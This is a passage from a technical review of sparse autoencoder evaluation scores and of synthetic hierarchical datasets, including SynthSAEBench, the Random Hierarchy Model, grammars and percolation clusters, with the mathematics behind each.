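Chanin argues that the swing in SCR, from +0.90 to −0.10, is too large to come from the random choice of tasks. This is hard to establish with five SAEs per variant and one set of tasks. Across random orderings of five items, rank correlations have a standard deviation of 0.5, and swapping two adjacent items is enough to lower a perfect correlation to +0.90. Chanin acknowledges in his limitations section that the swing combines real differences between the variants with sampling noise. Sparse probing also moved by a full point, from 0.00 to +1.00. He attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relation between MCC and L0 in that variant, but a similar irregularity could explain SCR's −0.10.

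TPP's agreement with MCC also depends on the configuration. When Chanin included the damaged SAEs and the oracle, the correlation between the two was +0.18 on the original model but between +0.65 and +0.77 on the variants. For sparse probing on single rare features, the correlation was +0.23 on the original model, +0.73 with higher firing rates and +0.67 with more variable strengths. Chanin attributes this to rare features becoming readable through correlated latents when they fire often enough. That fits the variant with higher firing rates, but the other variant changed the features' strengths, not their target rates.

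A researcher who tested SCR on only one of these configurations could therefore have approved or rejected it, depending on which one they used. A good correlation on one configuration is weak evidence that a score will work on a language model, because nobody knows how often or how strongly the model's features fire. A failure on one reasonable configuration is more informative because it disproves the assumption that a higher score always means a better SAE, though it doesn't show whether the score fails on real activations.

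Chanin also tested SCR and TPP on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using checks that do not require known features. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of TPP at its standard setting was 39% of its average, compared with 0.2% for the most reliable version of sparse probing. He also scored four SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR fell even at its standard setting for two of the four. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

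Some published rankings rest partly on TPP and SCR. Karvonen and colleagues reported in their SAEBench paper that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures, including these two. The Matryoshka design also led on feature absorption and has the best F1 on SynthSAEBench, so its reputation doesn't depend on TPP and SCR. But anyone who used either score to choose between close variants may have chosen at random. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each, the variant with the best TPP was different for every seed, and so was the variant with the best SCR.

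The most reliable sparse probing score uses a method from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025). It covers 113 datasets instead of five and tunes the probe's penalty on held-out data. Even this version separated variants of one design poorly.

### Scores that need language

Two SAEBench scores, automated interpretation and RAVEL, could not be tested on SynthSAEBench because its features have no meaning in words. For automated interpretation, a language model reads the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict where else the latent fires, and the score is how often it is right. Synthetic features are random directions, so there is nothing for the first model to describe. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents alters one fact about an entity and leaves others alone. For example, the change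 might make a model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French. This requires a language model that has learned such facts.

Other evidence suggests caution about automated interpretation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) found that SAE latents from transformers with random weights were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A random network still preserves some of its input's structure, so the latents may describe patterns in the text. A high score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. Shuffling the decoder also left this score unchanged, at 0.79.

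### Random baselines on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues found that most designs in their synthetic test missed over 90% of the true features despite explaining most of the variance. Other scores might be just as misleading as explained variance, so they tested scores on a language model by applying them to SAEs that had been given little chance to learn.

They trained three restricted SAEs alongside each normal one. The frozen decoder keeps random directions throughout training, and the frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs excite each latent most. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents:

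| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the normal SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match normal SAEs and that good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

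Saying that the baselines "match" normal SAEs is too strong. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each score, which is the frozen decoder for sparse probing and the soft-frozen decoder for RAVEL, and no single baseline performs comparably to normal SAEs on all the scores. Across three layers of two language models, normal SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on sparse probing and RAVEL. With only three training runs per SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the other 19 is not evidence that the two perform equally well.

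The soft-frozen baseline, which does best overall, is also not very random. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with an average similarity of about 0.02. Turning it 37 degrees towards that feature raises the similarity to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has virtually no chance of aligning fully with an arbitrary feature, but partial alignment may be enough for a good score. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still permits a similarity of about 0.3 to a given feature, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

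For sparse probing, Chanin's shuffling experiment shows why freezing the decoder is a weak test: the score depends only on the encoder, which is still trained. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test, and the resulting SAE still scores 0.64, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the SAE's size, since some of its 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Researchers should therefore compare the normal SAE's 0.72 with 0.64, not 0.50. RAVEL scores need a similar correction. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE scored 0.49 on RAVEL, compared with 0.53 for a normal SAE, even though the frozen SAE explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was at chance.

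In the synthetic half of the study, TopK recovered far more features than the other designs. Frozen versions of TopK also came close to the normal one on Gemma-2-2B, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that its success on the synthetic data was an artefact of that data's simplicity. But if we can't tell from these scores that an SAE has found true features, we also can't use them to conclude that TopK failed to do so.

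Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured the average similarity between true features and their closest learned directions. With 20 active latents, TopK reached 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK, found an MCC of about 0.75 for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka with the same number of active latents. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the two measures differ and Korznikov and colleagues kept the training settings from their own test. Still, the two groups reached very different views of how well BatchTopK and Matryoshka recover the same known features. Sharing a dataset evidently does not make results comparable unless researchers also use the same training settings and score.

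Theory supports the general worry about reconstruction. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, derives a closed-form solution for what an SAE learns from superposed features, and finds that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features except in extreme cases. Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless describe their revised paper as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three frozen baselines on the same data and report the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each score.

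## Branching trees and grammars: hierarchies that can be solved mathematically

Because SynthSAEBench is hierarchical, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could only approximate its firing rates in advance and had to measure the true ones. But some hierarchical data are simple enough that theorists can calculate what a network will learn from them, in what order, and how much data it needs. Two examples are properties that pass down a branching tree, as traits do in evolution, and grammars that expand one symbol into several smaller ones.

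### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that learns facts such as "a canary can fly". The input $x$ names an item, and the output $\hat{y}$ lists the item's properties:

$$\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x .$$

The network has two layers of weights but no ReLU or other non-linear step. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but it would learn them differently.

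Their smallest dataset has four items and seven properties:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition splits a table like this into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern gives every item and every property a number, and its singular value $s$ measures how strongly it appears in the data. In this table, each item has three properties. The canary shares two of them with the salmon and one with the oak or the rose. These overlaps determine the patterns:

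| Pattern | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value | Time to learn, two layers | Time to learn, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | + | + | + | + | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Canary against salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The patterns follow the levels of the tree, and the broader ones have larger singular values.

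The learning times come from an exact solution. Let $a$ be the strength with which the network currently reproduces a pattern. If the weights start small, learning is gradual and each item has its own input unit, the patterns develop almost independently, each according to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The factor $a$ appears because the change in each layer is proportional to the strength of the other. A pattern therefore grows very slowly at first, then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. Going from a small strength $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of the final value takes about

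$$\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}.$$

In a one-layer network, the factor $1/s$ is missing, so all patterns take about the same time to learn. The table uses $\tau = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$.

Learning in stages leads to temporary mistakes. These are the predictions for "flies" if the network finishes each pattern before the next one begins:

| Patterns learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
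|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| And animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| And canary against salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network comes close to predicting a 50% chance that a salmon can fly, although no training example supports this. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children's belief that worms have bones. They prove that a one-layer network never makes temporary errors of this kind.

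Instead of a hand-made table, a random process on a tree can generate the properties of a set of items, with each leaf representing one item. Each property starts at the root as +1 or −1, with equal probability. On each branch it keeps its value or, with a small probability, flips. The value that reaches a leaf is that item's value for the property. Repeating the process produces any number of properties. Items whose branches split more recently tend to agree on more of them.

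For a tree with $P$ leaves and $D$ levels, numbered from 0 at the root, let $M_k$ be the number of nodes at level $k$. Let $q_k$ be the average product of two items' values when their last common ancestor is at that level, with $q_{-1} = 0$ and $q_{D-1} = 1$. The squared singular value of a level-$l$ pattern is then proportional to

$$\lambda_l = P\sum_{k=l}^{D-1}\frac{q_k-q_{k-1}}{M_k}.$$

Every term is positive, and finer levels have fewer terms, so broader patterns always have larger singular values. In a four-item tree with a 10% chance of flipping on each branch, siblings have an overlap of 0.64 and cousins 0.41. The singular values are proportional to 1.57, 0.91, 0.60 and 0.60, and the four patterns are the same as before.

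Other hierarchies can reverse the order. If birds and fish were less alike than two random items, their average product would be negative, and the distinction between them could have a larger singular value than the one between animals and plants. Saxe and colleagues suggest that such similarities could explain why people often learn "bird" before "animal" or "robin".

They also derived when a network can find a category at all. Suppose $K_o$ items share $K_f$ properties, each present with probability $p$, while every other combination of item and property occurs with probability $q$. With $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties in total, the outcome depends on a single number:

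$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}.$$

The network learns nothing about the category if $C$ is 1 or less. When the first factor is 1, a category with 40 items and 40 properties in a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties has $C \approx 1.26$, which is just high enough for the network to learn it.

The solution also describes the hidden activations. An item's position along each pattern is its number in that pattern times $\sqrt{a}$, but the whole arrangement may be rotated, so individual neurons respond to mixtures of patterns. If two networks are trained from different small initial weights, their neurons respond differently, but the similarities between items are the same in both. A researcher who compared the networks neuron by neuron would wrongly conclude that they had learned different things.

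The dataset is not a good test for SAEs. The network represents "animals against plants" as one axis with a positive and a negative end. SAE latents cannot be negative, so an SAE would need two of them to represent this axis. All four items also have non-zero positions on the two broadest patterns, so the code is not sparse.

The exact solution depends on the network being linear. Without a ReLU, a network cannot filter out interference, so the theory does not cover superposition. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their network captures very little of how people use knowledge, and that it misses, for example, how the meaning of a fact depends on context. However, they reproduce earlier simulations in which a non-linear network showed the same progression, separating animals from plants before it separated individual species.

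### The Random Hierarchy Model

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing a hidden symbol with a string of symbols. One starts with a single symbol and applies rules until only visible symbols, such as words, remain, which produces a compositional hierarchy. If each rule has a probability, the grammar defines a distribution over sentences. These probabilistic grammars can produce dependencies over any distance, but *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) notes that they cannot in general be solved analytically.

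In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) made the grammar regular enough to analyse. Their Random Hierarchy Model starts from a class label and applies exactly $L$ levels of rules. Each rule replaces one symbol with $s$ symbols from the level below, and each symbol has $m$ equally likely expansions, which they call synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion. The rules are chosen at random once, then fixed. The network must predict the class from the symbols at the lowest level.

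Here is a small example with two classes, two levels, and two expansions per symbol:

| Symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB or CA |
| Class 2 | BC or AC |
| A | xy or zx |
| B | yy or xz |
| C | zz or yx |

Class 1 might expand to AB and then to "xyxz". Replacing "xy" with its synonym "zx" gives "zxxz", which is still in class 1. Each class has eight possible sequences.

A network could memorise every sequence, but their number explodes as the hierarchy grows. An input has $d = s^L$ symbols, and with $n_c$ classes there are

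$$n_c\,m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

possible inputs. With ten classes, three levels, pairs of symbols, ten symbols per level and ten expansions each, inputs are only eight symbols long, but there are 100 million of them. Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to this total. Deep networks needed only about

$$P^* = n_c\,m^L,$$

which is 10,000 in this case. A fourth level would raise the requirement to 100,000 examples and the number of possible inputs to $10^{16}$.

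The saving comes from grouping synonyms. Once a network treats "xy" and "zx" as the same thing, it can replace each pair with one symbol, which halves the length of the input. Doing this $L$ times leaves only the class.

The training data doesn't identify synonyms, but the network can learn them from how often each pair occurs with each class. Pairs with the same class frequencies are probably synonyms. In the small grammar, inputs that begin with "xy" or "zx" are equally likely to belong to either class. Inputs that begin with "zz" or "yx" always belong to class 1, and those that begin with "yy" or "xz" always belong to class 2.

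The formula for $P^*$ follows from asking how much data this counting requires. In the larger example, a class can lead to a pair at a given position in $m^L = 1{,}000$ ways, spread over 100 possible pairs, so an average of ten ways per pair. Because the rules are random, this number varies by about $\sqrt{10}$ from pair to pair, or 32% of the average. That variation is the signal. A training set of $P$ examples contains about $P/1{,}000$ with a given class and a given pair, so the sampling noise is about $1/\sqrt{P/1{,}000}$. It falls to 32% when $P$ reaches 10,000. In general, signal and noise are equal when

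$$\frac{m^L}{mv} = \frac{P}{n_c\,m\,v},$$

where $v$ is the number of symbols per level. It cancels, leaving $P = n_c m^L$.

To check that networks group synonyms, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed, compared with the difference between two random inputs. This sensitivity and the test error both fell towards zero at about $P^*$ examples. Synonyms at the lowest level stopped mattering from the second layer onwards, those at the next level from the third, and so on. The measure works without a probe and without assuming that the network represents symbols as directions.

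Hierarchy alone was not enough for deep networks to learn the task. In another version, the researchers kept the hierarchy but chose rules that made every pair occur equally often in every class. Pair counts then gave no information about the class, and deep networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

The grammar is compositional overall, but it also contains an is-a relation. Because no two symbols share an expansion, "xy" in the first position always implies A, just as "comma" implies "punctuation". An SAE with latents for "xy" and "zx" would not need one for A, so there is an incentive for absorption. This incentive should disappear in layers that have fully grouped the synonyms, because the activations there no longer distinguish "xy" from "zx". An SAE's success could therefore depend on the layer, even with the same data and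 network.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues made a rough check of the formula on real data using CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the formula gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support, because nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in photographs, and the range they chose is wide.

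### Power-law frequencies and real text

In the original model, all expansions are equally common, whereas some words are more common than others. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) assigned frequencies proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$ to the rules at one level, where $k$ is a rule's rank. They set the number of classes equal to $v$.

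For classification, this changed the shape of the learning curve. With equal frequencies, the error drops steeply around $P^*$. With power-law frequencies, it stays high until about $vm^{L-1}$ examples and then falls as

$$P^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

With $a = 1$, a hundred times more data reduces the error tenfold. The network needs more examples to learn rare expansions, and a single unfamiliar expansion can make it misclassify the input.

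When the network instead had to predict the last symbol from the ones before it, the power law did not affect the long-run rate of improvement. This task has its own steps. With more data, weaker correlations between distant symbols become detectable, and the network can reconstruct a larger part of the tree. Each further level needs about $m^2$ times as much data and multiplies the remaining excess loss (the loss above its eventual minimum) by about $m/v^{s-1}$. The excess loss therefore falls as

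$$P^{-\log(v^{s-1}/m)/(2\log m)} .$$

In experiments with $s = 2$, $v = 32$ and $m = 8$, each level takes 64 times as much data as the one before and removes three quarters of the excess, which gives an exponent of 1/3. Transformers followed this trend whether the lowest-level rules were equally frequent, followed power laws or put all the probability on one expansion per symbol.

A testbed's designer therefore can't tell from the data alone whether frequencies matter, because the same change to the grammar sets the rate of improvement in one task and barely affects it in the other. For the same reason, a long tail of rare words may not be the cause of the power-law improvement of language models, which predict the next token.

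Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, applied the reasoning about distant correlations to real text, without a synthetic model. They used two measurements. The correlation between tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them as $n^{-\beta}$, and the excess uncertainty about the next token shrinks with the amount of context as $n^{-\gamma}$. In a dataset of $P$ tokens, sampling noise hides correlations weaker than about $1/\sqrt{P}$. The longest useful context $n^*$ therefore satisfies

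$$(n^*)^{-\beta} = P^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)},$$

and the excess loss falls as

$$(n^*)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The group trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on TinyStories, which contains simple stories written by language models, and on Wikipedia articles. The formula predicted the rate of improvement well on both datasets, with no adjustable parameters. The formula assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context within reach, and the researchers expect this to be false for shallow networks.

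There are too many possible contexts to measure $\gamma$ by counting, so the group estimated it from the losses of trained models and got 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. The prediction therefore depends partly on neural networks. On TinyStories, though, three types of transformer gave consistent values, which makes it more plausible that $\gamma$ is a property of the text.

These values also show how much the grammar differs from language. In the grammar with $v = 32$ and $m = 8$, moving up one level doubles the context and removes 75% of the excess uncertainty, which corresponds to $\gamma = 2$. In TinyStories, doubling the context removes only about 20%. Most of the benefit of context in this grammar comes from the nearest symbols, whereas in real text it is spread over much longer distances. The argument about correlations also held for real text, but a network trained on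 this grammar would gain far less from representing distant context than one trained on real text.

### Grammars with fewer restrictions

The Random Hierarchy Model's mathematical solution depends on a fixed tree. Every input has the same length, and position alone determines which symbols belong together. In English, however, where a phrase ends depends on the words. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart list the fixed tree as a limitation, along with the absence of context, since a symbol's expansion never depends on its neighbours.

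*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) relaxes the first restriction by mixing rules that produce two symbols with rules that produce three. With two levels, a sentence can have four to nine symbols, and a network has to find the boundaries as well as the synonyms. The number of levels is still fixed.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used grammars closer in difficulty to real syntax. Their grammars generate sentences that can be hundreds of tokens long and are locally ambiguous, so a short stretch of text does not reveal which rule produced it. Parsing such a sentence requires dynamic programming, which stores possible analyses of short stretches and uses them to build analyses of longer ones. GPT-style models nevertheless learned the grammars accurately and generated valid sentences. BERT-style models, which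 read a whole text at once instead of predicting it from left to right, did worse on very deeply nested grammars. Models also did better when they encoded relative rather than absolute position, and they needed some grammatical errors in their training data to cope with a corrupted beginning.

The ambiguity makes these grammars a harder test than the Random Hierarchy Model, in which every group of visible symbols has exactly one parent. The calculation of $P^*$ also no longer works, because it relies on a pair of symbols identifying the hidden symbol above it. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore had to train models to find out what the models would learn.

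A network trained on data from a known grammar may not learn the grammar's tree structure. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a grammar and a simpler, non-hierarchical rule. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical rule. The same paper also cites work in which the operations of BERT-like transformers resembled a standard algorithm for inferring a sentence's structure. A researcher who wants to use a grammar as ground truth for activations therefore has to check whether the network learned the tree.

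The same caution applies to SAEs, which Menon and colleagues (2025) have trained on models of formal languages. Researchers can compare the SAE latents with the grammar's hidden symbols, but a latent that fires whenever the input contains a noun phrase may only reflect information that the model doesn't use. To check, a researcher can change the latent so that it indicates a verb phrase instead. If the model uses the latent, it should then predict the words that the grammar allows after a verb phrase. The comparison also needs several SAEs, because on other synthetic data the recovered features depended on the SAE's size and L0 even when the ground truth was the same.

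### Parts and wholes in images

Images have compositional hierarchies too, and some vision models, such as capsule networks, are meant to recognise parts and assemble them into objects. Researchers usually train capsule networks only to name the object in a picture, and a correct name doesn't show that the network found the parts. Photographs rarely come with labels for every part. *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) therefore uses generated images of lines, characters made of lines, and words made of characters. The generator records each object's class and its pose, which includes properties such as position and size.

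When the parts are known, one can test a model's ability to find them in an image separately from its ability to assemble given parts into wholes. Levi and van der Wilk first trained a capsule network, CapsNet, and an ordinary convolutional network to classify images of single objects. With few training images, CapsNet was much less accurate than the convolutional network.

They then trained another convolutional network to locate the parts, and gave its last hidden activations to fresh copies of both classifiers in place of the images. Both now learned from far fewer examples and performed about equally well. So CapsNet's weakness was in extracting parts from images. It was also no better than an ordinary network at assembling the parts, which capsules were supposed to be good at.

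The diagnosis depends on what those activations contained. The network that produced them had learned to predict the poses of parts without class labels, but its activations may have held other useful information about the image. The experiment also covers only one capsule model.

To test assembly alone, the researchers gave the models the exact parts of one to three objects in random order and had them output the objects. With at least two layers, a SetTransformer, which uses attention but ignores the order of its inputs, had less than a tenth of the other models' error. With one layer, it had no such advantage, and doubling its width barely helped. The second layer seems to perform a necessary step, and Levi and van der Wilk suggest using mechanistic interpretability to find it.

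SynDaCaTE has no theory comparable to those for the branching tree or the Random Hierarchy Model, so all these conclusions come from training networks and comparing them. Its images are also much simpler than photographs, with no noise, shadows or reflections and only 21 types of object.

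## Critical percolation: a dataset that is hierarchical at every scale

The designer fixes the number of levels in the branching tree and the Random Hierarchy Model, but not in Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson's dataset. Its samples form clusters, and each cluster splits into two smaller ones with the same statistical properties, which split again, down to single samples. The hierarchy is taxonomic, because every sample in a smaller cluster also belongs to the larger one. The clusters come from percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics that gives exact values for many of their properties.

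### Filling a lattice at random

Percolation fills each site of a large grid with probability $p$, independently of the others. Neighbouring filled sites belong to the same cluster. If $p$ is small, all the clusters are small. Above a threshold $p_c$, one cluster extends across the whole grid, however large the grid is.

Clusters contain many loops in two dimensions, but loops are rare in high dimensions because a path can continue in so many directions. A random path that never turns straight back closes a square in its first four steps about 7% of the time in two dimensions, but only about once in 40,000 tries in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, we can therefore treat a cluster as a tree and replace the grid with the Bethe lattice, an infinite tree in which every site has the same number of neighbours, $z$. For a grid with $d$ dimensions, $z = 2d$.

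The threshold is now easy to find. Suppose we reach a filled site from one of its neighbours. It has $z-1$ other neighbours, of which $p(z-1)$ are filled on average. If this number is below 1, the cluster dies out, and if it is above 1, the cluster can grow forever. The threshold is therefore

$$p_c = \frac{1}{z-1} = \frac{1}{2d-1},$$

or about 0.5% in 100 dimensions. Below the threshold, the cluster around a randomly chosen filled site has an average size of

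$$\frac{p_c(1+p)}{p_c-p}.$$

In 100 dimensions, this is about 10 at 90% of the threshold and about 100 at 99%. At the threshold, it has no limit.

Brill (2024), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, uses this average to derive how common clusters of each size are. Assume that at the threshold the number of clusters of size $s$ falls as $s^{-\tau}$. Slightly below the threshold, the same law holds up to a cut-off proportional to $(p_c-p)^{-2}$, beyond which clusters quickly become very rare. The average size around a random site is then proportional to the sum of $s^2 \cdot s^{-\tau}$ up to the cut-off, which grows as the cut-off to the power $3-\tau$, or

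$$(p_c-p)^{-2(3-\tau)} .$$

The exact formula grows as $(p_c-p)^{-1}$. The two agree only if $2(3-\tau)=1$, so $\tau = 5/2$.

A similar argument gives the clusters' dimension. Near the threshold, the number of links between two sites of the same cluster typically grows as the square root of the cluster's size. A path that turns at random covers a straight-line distance proportional to the square root of its length. A cluster's width $R$ therefore grows as $s^{1/4}$, or

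$$s \propto R^4 .$$

Doubling the width of a cluster multiplies its number of sites by 16, as it would for a solid four-dimensional object. The clusters are four-dimensional even if the surrounding space has 100 or 1,000 dimensions. They are also fractals, so a small part has the same kind of structure as the whole.

The dataset therefore has the properties that researchers attribute to natural data. Cluster sizes follow the law $s^{-5/2}$, which has a long tail, and the intrinsic dimension is low. Each sample belongs to only one cluster, so most clusters are irrelevant to any given sample. The hierarchy comes from the way clusters divide. Setting $p = p_c$ produces all of these properties, whereas SynthSAEBench requires choosing firing rates and the shape of a tree.

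### Why data might sit near the threshold

Brill (2024) proposed modelling data this way in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. Each site stands for a possible input. A link joins two neighbouring inputs if a learner can handle them with the same rule, so one cluster might hold the inputs that call for writing Python and another those that call for playing chess. Brill assumes that the input format is unrelated to the structure of the task, and therefore models the links as random.

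The model does not determine $p$, but Brill argues that people select datasets from which learning is feasible. Far below the threshold, almost nothing generalises and a learner can only memorise. Far above it, the data form one object with as many dimensions as the input space, and learning it takes an enormous number of samples. Learning is both useful and efficient only near the threshold.

This argument supports $p$ being near the threshold, but the long tail requires it to be much closer. The formulas in Brill's derivation imply that clusters become exponentially rare beyond about 200 sites when $p$ is at 90% of the threshold, and beyond about 20,000 when it is at 99%. For the law to hold up to 200,000 sites, $p$ has to be within about 0.3% of the threshold. Brill offers no mechanism that would bring real data that close.

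The paper mainly aimed to explain why neural networks improve as a power of the amount of training data. Brill ranked the clusters by size, calculated that the $k$th largest cluster's size is proportional to $k^{-2}$, and predicted that an efficient learner's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples. In a test on simulated clusters, a nearest-neighbour predictor's error closely matched the theory. The test was favourable because the predictor knew each point's cluster and the true distances along it, and Brill fitted one constant per cluster.

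The ranking appears to give too much weight to large clusters. If the number of clusters of size $s$ falls as $s^{-5/2}$, the number with at least $s$ sites falls as $s^{-3/2}$, and the $k$th largest should have size proportional to $k^{-2/3}$. Brill instead used the probability that a random site lies in a cluster of at least size $s$, which falls only as $s^{-1/2}$. The simulations could not reveal the difference because each simulated cluster grew from a starting site, which favours large clusters in the same way. The predicted rate of improvement may therefore not apply to the 2026 dataset, which contains each cluster once.

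Language models also improve more slowly than the theory predicts. Brill cites two analyses of the same experiments, which found exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 instead of 0.5. Brill takes this as a sign that more efficient learning is possible, but it could equally mean that text does not have this structure.

In the random-lattice paper, Brill applied the model to interpretability by distinguishing context features, which identify the cluster or subcluster an input belongs to, from component features, which give the input's position within it. Context features could be single directions, as SAEs assume, but component features should need four dimensions each, because the clusters are four-dimensional. In these two papers, the target varied continuously within a cluster. The 2026 dataset replaces that continuous variation with a hierarchy that continues down to single points, so its latent variables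 correspond to context features at increasingly fine levels.

### Choosing the cluster sizes

A 100-dimensional lattice has far too many sites to simulate, so Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson use a generator that first sets the cluster sizes by adding data points one at a time. With probability $q$, a new point starts its own cluster. Otherwise it joins an existing cluster, chosen with probability proportional to its size, so large clusters grow faster. Network scientists call this preferential attachment.

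To find the right $q$, let $n_s$ be the number of clusters of size $s$ per data point. A new point joins a cluster of size $s-1$ with probability $(1-q)(s-1)n_{s-1}$, which creates a cluster of size $s$. It joins a cluster of size $s$ with probability $(1-q)s\,n_s$, which removes one. Once the proportions have settled, the number of clusters of size $s$ must grow by $n_s$ for each new point, so

$$n_s = (1-q)\bigl[(s-1)n_{s-1} - s\,n_s\bigr].$$

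Rearranging gives

$$\frac{n_s}{n_{s-1}} = \frac{s-1}{s-1+y}, \qquad y = \frac{2-q}{1-q}.$$

For large $s$, this ratio is about $1 - y/s$, so $n_s$ falls as $s^{-y}$. Setting $y = 5/2$ gives $q = 1/3$.

This matches percolation only for large clusters. By the same equations, 20% of the generated points are alone in their clusters, whereas at the percolation threshold about 37% of filled sites have no filled neighbour. The difference hardly matters for the experiments, which used only large clusters.

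### The cyclic coalescent

Each cluster also needs a hierarchy of latent variables and a tree of links between its points. To build the hierarchy, the algorithm starts with the points unconnected and adds the tree's links in random order. Because the tree has no loops, each link joins two separate groups. The algorithm then creates a latent variable that covers all the points in both groups and makes it the parent of the two groups' own latent variables. The last link creates the top latent variable, which covers the whole cluster.

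The rule also works in reverse. Removing a random link from a random tree leaves two smaller trees, and each is a random tree of its size. This is why the data have the same structure at every scale.

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson use an algorithm they call the cyclic coalescent to build the tree and the hierarchy at the same time. It arranges the points around a circle in random order, with each point starting as its own group. At each step, it draws one point at random from the whole cluster and a second point from the next group around the circle. It then links the two points and merges their groups.

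Here is a run with four points. The random circle is A, C, B, D, and then back to A.

| Step | First point drawn | Its group | Next group | Second point drawn | New link | New latent variable covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | D | D | B–D | B, D |
| 2 | D | B, D | A | A | D–A | A, B, D |
| 3 | C | C | A, B, D | B | C–B | A, B, C, D |

The links form the chain A–D–B–C. The top level of the hierarchy separates C from the other three, the next separates A from B and D, and the last separates B from D.

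Merging only with the next group may look as if it would bias the result, but the random circle prevents this. The mathematician Jim Pitman proved in 1999 that adding a random tree's links in random order merges two groups of sizes $n_i$ and $n_j$ with probability

$$\frac{n_i+n_j}{n(k-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $k$ the number of groups. After step 1, the pair B, D should therefore merge with A with probability 3/8. In the circle above, this happens whenever the first draw is B or D, so the probability is 1/2. If A and C had swapped places, it would happen only when the first draw was A, with probability 1/4. Both circles are equally likely, and the average is 3/8.

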